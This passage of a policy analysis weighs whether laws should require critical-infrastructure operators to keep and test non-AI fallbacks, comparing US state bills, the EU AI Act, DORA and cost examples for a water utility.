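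Agencies would also have assessed their AI every year and sent a summary to the state's technology department, but the public could not have seen it. An earlier version required companies as well as agencies to report serious AI failures, including any that needed manual intervention to prevent harm. The bill's author agreed to remove this requirement after industry opposed it and because it might conflict with other bills, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The reports could have helped show how often fallbacks are needed.

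The state Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0. According to GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), an Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, which in practice ended its chances for the 2025–2026 session.

| Bill | Return to human control | Plan for running without the AI | Yearly review | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no clear interval | Amended in February 2025 |
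| Montana, as enacted | No | No | No | No | In force since April 2025 |
| Ohio | No | No | No | No | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
| Virginia | No | No | Yes | No | Postponed in February 2026 |
| California | Human approval, with an exception | No | Yes | No | Held in committee in August 2026 |

### European rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets stricter rules on human control, but they do not apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The vendor must design such a system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The company using the system must assign trained, competent people to oversee it.

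The Act is weaker on what happens after somebody presses the stop button. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to faults, but this robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" leaves the choice of whether to use them to the vendor. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the AI to interrupt its operation safely when something is wrong. For the water company, that could mean just stopping a pump. Guidance may fill some of the gap. The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

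These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to high-risk AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Artificial Intelligence*.

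Banks already face rules much closer to the water company's programme. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial companies since January 2025. All but the smallest must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantial changes to the systems behind their critical functions. The tests must include simulated cyberattacks and switchovers to backup equipment. DORA also requires a separate yearly review, and companies must have a procedure for confirming that they have fully fixed the weaknesses their tests reveal.

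DORA covers computer systems in general, so a bank's AI falls under it even if it isn't classed as high-risk. A water regulator could copy DORA's structure but not its details, because a water utility may have to send staff to open valves, whereas a bank can switch to a second data centre.

### Whether the law should require a fallback

The best argument for a mandate is that a company with no replacement for its AI has a reason to leave the system running, even if it suspects the system is compromised, and hope it does no harm. Switching it off would interrupt the service, and that harm is immediate and visible. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, made this argument in written evidence to the UK Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

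The earlier chlorine example shows how strong this incentive could be. A missed fault costs the water company $500,000, and with a fallback, the company should switch once the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.4%. Suppose that without a fallback, switching off the AI means stopping the treatment works, at a cost of $300,000. The company would then save money by waiting until it was 60% sure of a fault. If stopping cost more than $500,000, switching off would cost the company more than leaving the AI on, even if it were certain of a fault.

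PauseAI UK pointed out that the bill would let the government order companies to disable equipment for national security reasons, but would not require companies to be able to do so or to keep the service running afterwards. The group proposed that companies identify their essential functions, maintain the ability to disable AI and run those functions without it, test both periodically, and report the results to the regulator. As a milder alternative, it suggested official guidance within 12 months, followed by binding rules if the guidance proved insufficient.

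PauseAI UK's main example is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers. The group acknowledged that this was an ordinary software error. The incident is good evidence that losing widely used software without a fallback is very disruptive, but it did not involve anyone choosing to keep a compromised system running. The arithmetic makes an incentive to do so plausible, but its effect on real companies is still unmeasured.

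A company can also have a financial reason to skip a test that is worthwhile for the public, because customers and hospitals bear part of any loss. The live test described earlier saves an average of $50,000 a year and costs $25,000, of which $5,000 is the risk of causing harm. If the company bears only 40% of any loss, it saves $20,000 but pays $22,000 (the $20,000 cost of running the test plus 40% of the $5,000 risk), so it will skip the test.

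Cost is a good argument against mandates, at least for small companies. The water company's yearly programme costs about $72,000 in wages, or 24 cents per customer. A town with 3,000 customers that needed only a fifth of the programme would pay $4.80 per customer, 20 times as much. According to MultiState, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's bill, told Pluribus News that most states were heading in the wrong direction on AI because of "fear-mongering", and that the result was unfair to business. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) supported a similar bill as a way for innovators to challenge overly burdensome rules.

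That objection applies to AI regulation in general, but less clearly to a fallback. The Mackinac Center, which favours the right to compute, believed Montana had adopted a shutdown mechanism and a yearly review, and it described them as part of a "short list of critical requirements for operating safely". Some supporters of light regulation would evidently accept both.

Rigid legal requirements are a more serious problem. A law that requires one test a year may draw effort away from the checks after each update, which are cheaper and often more valuable. A fixed test length would not suit every service, as the two-hour test for grid control centres would be too short for reservoirs. Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring a result, such as delivering the company's stated minimum service without the AI, and letting the company and its regulator agree on the method. But a vague rule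 makes it easy for companies to submit plans that would not work in practice, so the law would still have to require measurements from working equipment.

Duplication is easier to deal with. Grids, dams and stock exchanges already have test rules, and a Council of the EU text warns against overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations. Montana accepts any plan prepared under federal requirements, which removes the overlap, but the accepted plan may not cover AI. Virginia's bill is better because it accepts a federal plan only if the plan addresses substantially the same risks. The water company could then send the record of its October test to every authority that asks, provided the test disconnected the AI.

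A narrow mandate seems justified where losing the AI, or continuing to use a faulty one, could injure people within hours. The voluntary US guidance already recommends a failsafe that works without AI, so a mandate would mainly add the obligation to prove that it works. Small companies could share a test team or run a shorter programme. If regulators fine companies for failing a test, managers will choose mild days and easy scenarios to get good results. Fining companies only for skipping a test, hiding a result or missing a repair deadline would leave them free to run tests they might fail.
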